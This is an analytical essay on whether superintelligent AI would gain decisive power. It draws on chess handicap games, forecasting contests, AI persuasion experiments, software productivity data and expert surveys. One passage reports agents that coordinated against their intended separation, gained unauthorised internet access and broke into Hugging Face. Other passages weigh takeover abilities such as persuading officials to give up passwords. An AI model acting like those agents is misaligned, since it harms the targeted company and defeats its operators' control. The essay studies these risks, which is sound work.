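An early estimate suggested that extra material can outweigh much greater skill in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chess program AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and treated the loss of a queen as equivalent to losing about 2,000 points. By that estimate, a grandmaster rated 2,500 should easily beat AlphaZero if it starts without its queen. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who put his own rating at about 1,100, played handicap games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess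 programs. Stockfish could not reliably beat him without its queen.

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, so it plays too cautiously when it is far behind. A separate group of developers built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for handicap games and trained them against imitations of human players. Lichess's *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random protects a player from exploitation, but a player who can predict the opponent's habits can do better.

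Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on these bots, reported many of their results in computer chess forum threads such as *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The results of slow games at rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's wins | Draws | Human wins |
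|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Three players from the world's top 50 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 27 | 11 | 0 |
| Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Slow (classical) | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Strong players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |
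| Queen | Players rated above 3,000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | 1 minute | 338 | 50 | 58 |

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played Leela at all three handicaps. He drew a match of very fast games at queen odds, then lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds with slightly more time (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

The time limit makes a large difference. Leela moves within seconds even in slow games, so the extra time helps only the human. The Leela Chess Zero project calculates that Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones. Part of this gap of nearly 600 points may come from the choice of opponents, because the bots tend to earn higher performance ratings against stronger players. If only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the rating in slow games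 rises to 2,417 and the gap shrinks to about 490.

Kaufman estimates that in slow games a fair handicap is a knight against a strong grandmaster (rated about 2,600) or a rook against an international master (about 2,400). In fast games the chess engine Leela can give a rook to the best players in the world and a queen to players just below international master. With an intermediate handicap, in which it gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, Leela defeated nearly every titled player who accepted a public challenge. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

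The forum post was therefore wrong about fast games, but it may be right about slow ones. If giving the opponent more time lowers Leela's rating about as much at queen odds as at rook odds, Leela without a queen would have a rating of around 1,800 in slow games. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score about 98% against it.

These figures come mostly from people who work on the bots, though anyone can look up many of the games on Lichess. Casual players may also try less hard than they would in a tournament. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the online statistics may overstate Leela's strength, because the person who compiled it won more often than they predicted. The Jerusalem games are better evidence, because the players competed for prizes under conditions that ruled out cheating. Nobody there won a game at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

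What skill can achieve also depends on the resources available. In the discussion of those statistics, a commenter who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess played against Leela, which started without its bishops and knights, and won within nine attempts. Leela had too few pieces to create many complications, so the commenter could check each possible threat in turn.

### How far chess resembles the world

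Chess shows that an advantage in skill can defeat an advantage in resources, at least when the more skilled player has enough pieces left and the opponent is short of time. But the amount of skill needed to make up for a given disadvantage in resources probably does not carry over to other conflicts, because chess differs from them in some ways that favour the more skilled side and in others that favour the side with more resources.

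Chess may understate what ability can achieve, because a chess player can only use the pieces on the board, while an able competitor in a real conflict can earn money, recruit allies or invent a new weapon. But the weaker side in a real conflict can also ask for help, change the rules or refuse to take part. For example, a government facing a hostile AI could use other AI systems against it, whereas the players in Jerusalem could not consult a computer.

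Leela also trained on huge numbers of games, and by December 2025 its handicap bots had played more than a million against the public. Nobody can practise seizing power that many times under realistic conditions. Stockfish's failure against a weak amateur suggests that general skill at a game is not enough without a good model of the opponent's mistakes. An AI that has learned from most of what people have written might have such a model, but that model would be less certain than one learned from complete records of games.

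The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reject the idea that AI will take over by out-planning everyone, which they call playing "3-dimensional chess". The chess handicap results neither support nor refute their view, because a chess position is fully visible and a game ends within hours. Such games show little about plans that must keep working through years of unexpected events.

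### Forecasting

Forecasters have to deal with those surprises. Their usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses a version in which a perfect score is 0 and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, the best participants were called superforecasters. In the first year they scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants, where a lower score means more accurate forecasts. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, and they beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects,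 so skill at forecasting is partly general.

Tetlock's earlier research found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasts are impossible because the events are too complex. No forecaster can predict far ahead where chaos amplifies small errors. These limits are compatible with the contest's results, since its questions were mostly about the next few months.

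AI was still worse at forecasting than the best people in October 2025. On ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101 on a version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. The institute projected from the trend that AI would catch up in late 2026. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to who is ahead now.

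A small gap like this one is hard to interpret because uncertainty limits every forecaster's score. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out. On Sotala's scale, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

and one who says 50% has an expected score of 0.50. The best possible forecaster can therefore improve on ignorance by only 0.08. If the event has a 98% chance, the best possible score is about 0.04, and the room for improvement is 0.46.

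Gains in accuracy must therefore shrink as questions get closer to a coin toss, so an average can hide a large difference. If nine-tenths of the questions in a contest leave no room for skill, an average lead of 0.02 means a lead of 0.2 on the rest. To measure how far AI could surpass people, a contest would have to report results separately for questions on which further research can change the answer.

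Lack of feedback can limit skill too. Sotala cites James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. An AI in the analysts' position would also have trouble learning from its mistakes, however quickly it could think.

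### Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into almost anything would need few resources of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading AI models and people could persuade others, in four experiments with 6,923 participants to be persuaded.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

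In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
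| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points in the first experiment, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

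The second experiment also tested where the advantage came from. AI had replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). AI therefore seems to win by supplying more information in the time available. The experiment provides no evidence that its arguments are better, word for word, than those of the best people.

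This leaves open whether anyone could be much more persuasive than a champion debater in a short message, which is relevant to the headroom premise. It matters less for the power premise, because an AI trying to persuade someone has no reason to write slowly. The advantage might shrink in speech, because listeners can take in only a limited number of words a minute.

The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers had a week's notice but no paid preparation or practice conversations, so the comparison was harder on them than the earlier experiments were on the debaters.

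Running many copies of an AI may add more to its influence than greater skill at persuasion. If an AI is one and a half times as persuasive as a debater but can hold a thousand times as many conversations, nearly all of its extra influence comes from the number of conversations. That influence depends on people being willing to talk to it. The experiments used short written conversations and ordinary requests, so they did not test whether an AI could win someone's trust over months, or persuade a wary official to hand over money, passwords or authority while colleagues argued against it.

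### From code to useful software

Economic output is a broader test, because many people have to work on a product before anyone benefits from it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared their output.

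The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

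Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. If the two inputs are weighted equally, as in the earlier laboratory example, an elasticity this low would limit the gain from unlimited AI output to 26% at each stage.

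The study was not a randomised experiment. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it could not measure code quality directly. The apps may have attracted few users because they were poor or because people take time to find new ones. Still, the study is strong evidence that being much better at one task can have a small effect on the final result.

This evidence is weaker for a superintelligence, which could presumably do the reviewing and releasing as well. The lack of users is a different kind of obstacle, because people have limited time to spend on apps and better software cannot increase total use forever. Better software could still take users from its rivals. In a contest for a fixed prize, a moderate advantage in ability may be enough to win most of the prize, even when the same advantage would hardly raise total output. Mueller's objection that calculation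 does not bring control over resources is therefore stronger for production than for such contests.

### People and other animals

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is the best-known argument for the power premise. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and a bigger difference between AI and people might matter even more.

The history of our species complicates this argument. Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Their brains have not grown since then, but their power over nature has increased enormously. Most of that increase must have come from larger populations and from knowledge passed between generations.

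Individuals without the right knowledge can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people knew how to feed themselves. Experimental evidence also supports this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-old children were about as good as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others.

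Intelligence was still necessary, since no other species has accumulated knowledge on this scale, even when people have raised its young. The comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than Bostrom's. Crossing some threshold of intelligence allowed humans to accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge then gave them most of their power. This does not imply that a second increase in intelligence would have a similar effect.

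But this reply is less reassuring than it seems, because if culture and population are what made people powerful, large collectives of AI could have both. AI systems learn much of our accumulated knowledge from human writing, and they can be copied without the need to raise children. They would, however, face opponents far better prepared than gorillas were, with laws, weapons and AI of their own. Human dominance also has limits, since people have eradicated smallpox but not rats.

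### Strategy, invention and many copies

The abilities that would matter most in a takeover are the hardest to test. In all the experiments above, someone other than the system chose the goal, and none required a system to decide what to pursue over several years, gather the means and adapt when rivals responded. The software study looked at better tools for making familiar products, so it cannot show how much faster a superintelligence would invent new kinds of technology. Physical experiments would take up much of the time in that work.

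Collectives are easier to study. Researchers could give 1, 10 and 100 copies of the same model the same task and budget, then measure how much more the larger groups achieve. They could also put two groups in a long business or military simulation and, as with handicaps in chess, reduce the more capable group's starting resources until the two did equally well.

As in chess, the designers of such a simulation would have to decide in advance which actions are possible, and a superintelligence's most powerful move might be one they had not thought of. Letting the groups compete in real markets or on real computer networks would remove that limit, but an AI being tested on its ability to gain power might then gain it in the real world.

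## What experts believe and why they disagree

AI researchers know more than most people about what speeds up or slows down research, so their opinions are useful where nobody has run an experiment. However, most surveys of them cover when human-level machines will arrive or how dangerous AI is, and few cover the assumptions about superintelligence.

### A question about the explosion itself

The best exception comes from AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, Grace led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023. Each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

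AI Impacts asked how likely it was that one argument about AI progress is "broadly correct", and 299 people answered. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
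|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

About half of the researchers thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being right. But the question concerns technology in general, so it combines the feedback premise with part of the power premise. Someone who expects explosive progress in AI research, but expects laboratories and factories to hold back other technologies, should answer "unlikely".

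The other two questions asked what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become about ten times faster within two years, and 80% within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the figures were 10% and 60%. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported similar results from a poll of 170 people in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years, and 75% within thirty. Most of these respondents accepted that machines could surpass the human level but expected them to take decades more to reach superintelligence.

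### Wording

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published in September 2026, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When asked instead about machines doing every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that the two wordings made them think of different things.

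Even the format of an answer can affect people's estimates. In a 2023 survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in 100".

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had a similar problem. The institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had asked which of three scenarios would best match reality. A scenario can be the closest of three even if half its details are wrong, so the chance that all of it happens is lower than 23%. The institute agreed to correct the report.

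In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported the panel's views on AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. This definition is much stricter than the one used here, and the forecasts don't cover how fast AI would improve afterwards.

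### Who answers

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. It drew its list from six publication venues where the largest AI companies now publish less, so the sample probably includes too few people who see the newest systems. In 2023 Grace and colleagues limited what the invitations revealed about the questions, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk.

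Forecasts can vary considerably depending on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the most-cited AI authors put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level machines at 50%, compared with 75% for all respondents. Portfolio notes that the median member of LEAP expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Smaller polls are even harder to interpret. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought such AI already existed, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. They had all seen the same systems, so much of the difference is presumably about how much human help counts as "little".

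### How earlier forecasts fared

Across four AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2059, then to 2047 and 2042. The largest shift, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the release of ChatGPT. Different people answered each survey, but such a large change in one year suggests that the earlier forecasts rested on little evidence.

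Forecasts of nearer events have also tended to be too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

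People who underestimated AI's test scores have not necessarily underestimated the feedback loop, though. The institute found no clear relationship between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about AI. Nobody has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions, and a good record of forecasting benchmark scores is only indirect evidence of good judgement about such an explosion.

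### Inside and outside the AI companies

Interviews can reveal reasons for experts' views that survey percentages do not show. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

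Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies need to impress investors, and company researchers noted that firm believers often leave universities for the companies. One student said that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups therefore have social reasons for their views as well as evidence, so it is hard to tell how far the majority view in either group reflects the evidence. Company researchers have information that others lack, but outsiders can check it only if the companies publish it.

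Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is not an estimate for the whole field, because of how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten participants through recommendations and professional contacts.

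Participants were also told that an intelligence explosion would result in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the growth models, exponential growth is only the borderline case. A participant who expected capabilities to double at a steady rate and one who expected each doubling to come faster than the last could therefore both have agreed with the definition.

Field and colleagues asked people what would change their minds, and two of the answers could be tested. One doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new way of refining trained models and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company wanted AI that could judge research ideas in a field it had not trained on.

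### An attempt to find the cause

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. Some of the 22 participants were experts worried about AI, and the rest were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 2100.

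| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Participants' views hardly converged, and many did not attribute what change there was to the arguments they had heard. A lack of discussion therefore does not explain most of the disagreement.

The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

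A decisive question is hard to find because one result can greatly raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk only if the sceptic considers that result very unlikely. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of a finding that would raise this estimate at 10%. The finding could raise the estimate to 1.2% at most, since a 10% chance of a 1.2% risk already accounts for the whole 0.12%.

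In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues treat this as an example of AI escaping its limits, but they describe systems that keep running outside their operators' control as a future danger. The incident should worry sceptics somewhat, but it does not settle whether such systems are possible.

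The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI will become powerful enough to do such harm, which depends partly on feedback.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for this risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and are good at tasks that bring power.

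| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that will not seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
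| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews and asked the reviewers for their own probabilities. Thorstad's overall estimate was far below 0.001%, Garfinkel's was below 1%, and Soares's was above 75%.

Multiplication makes these differences look larger than they are on any one premise. Six answers of 96% multiply to 78%, and six of 8% multiply to less than 0.0001%. The separate answers are more informative because they show which premises to study. For example, if better evidence doubled Carlsmith's two 40% answers, his overall probability would rise from 5% to about 21%.

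Carlsmith's six premises do not include an intelligence explosion, so a reader can reject the feedback premise and still accept his argument. His fifth premise is close to the power premise, but it concerns AI that is already causing enormous damage. A similar review of the case for superintelligence would need separate questions about ability, feedback, headroom and power.

### What Hinton and his co-authors argue

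The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on 3 October that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion might happen soon.

The paper argues that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this could cause an intelligence explosion, and that the stakes justify preparing now. It recommends that governments make companies report how far they have automated research, and that governments develop ways of slowing that automation if necessary. It accepts that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion. None of these positions depends on the two extrapolations that attract the most attention.

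One forecast is that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that last months. This assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, even for tasks much longer than any METR has timed people doing.

The other is that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress would take five weeks. This calculation uses the standard growth model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

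With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model does not allow a λ above 1, and Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work as a friction. If λ is 0.6 and the returns ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, and in two of the three fields the returns ratio could plausibly be below 1. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, which millions of artificial researchers would probably raise immediately. The five-week figure depends on one set of assumptions, most of which the paper states openly.

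The paper's list of authors shows that concern about an intelligence explosion extends well beyond a few philosophers and forum writers. But the paper relies on existing evidence, some of it from its own authors. Davidson and Eth helped develop the growth models, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's June report on automating its research. The agreement of the 22 authors therefore does not amount to 22 independent tests.

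### When agreement counts as evidence

How much a large number of opinions adds depends on how far the people who hold them share the same errors. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. For the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, a correlation of only 0.1 would reduce the effective number to about 10. Surveying a million more would hardly increase it. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but people who read the same few arguments, or defer to the same colleagues, will share many errors.

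*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about human extinction or permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. The models were trained on much of the same text, so their answers would probably be similar whether or not 10% was a good estimate.

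Researchers also draw on their own experience, and their agreement means more when it rests on different evidence. If chip designers, economists and people who run large training experiments each concluded from their own data that the feedback loop was strong, a shared mistake would be less likely to explain their agreement. Surveys could help distinguish independent agreement from agreement based on the same evidence by asking, for each premise, whether people accept it, what evidence they relied on, and whether they had examined that evidence themselves.
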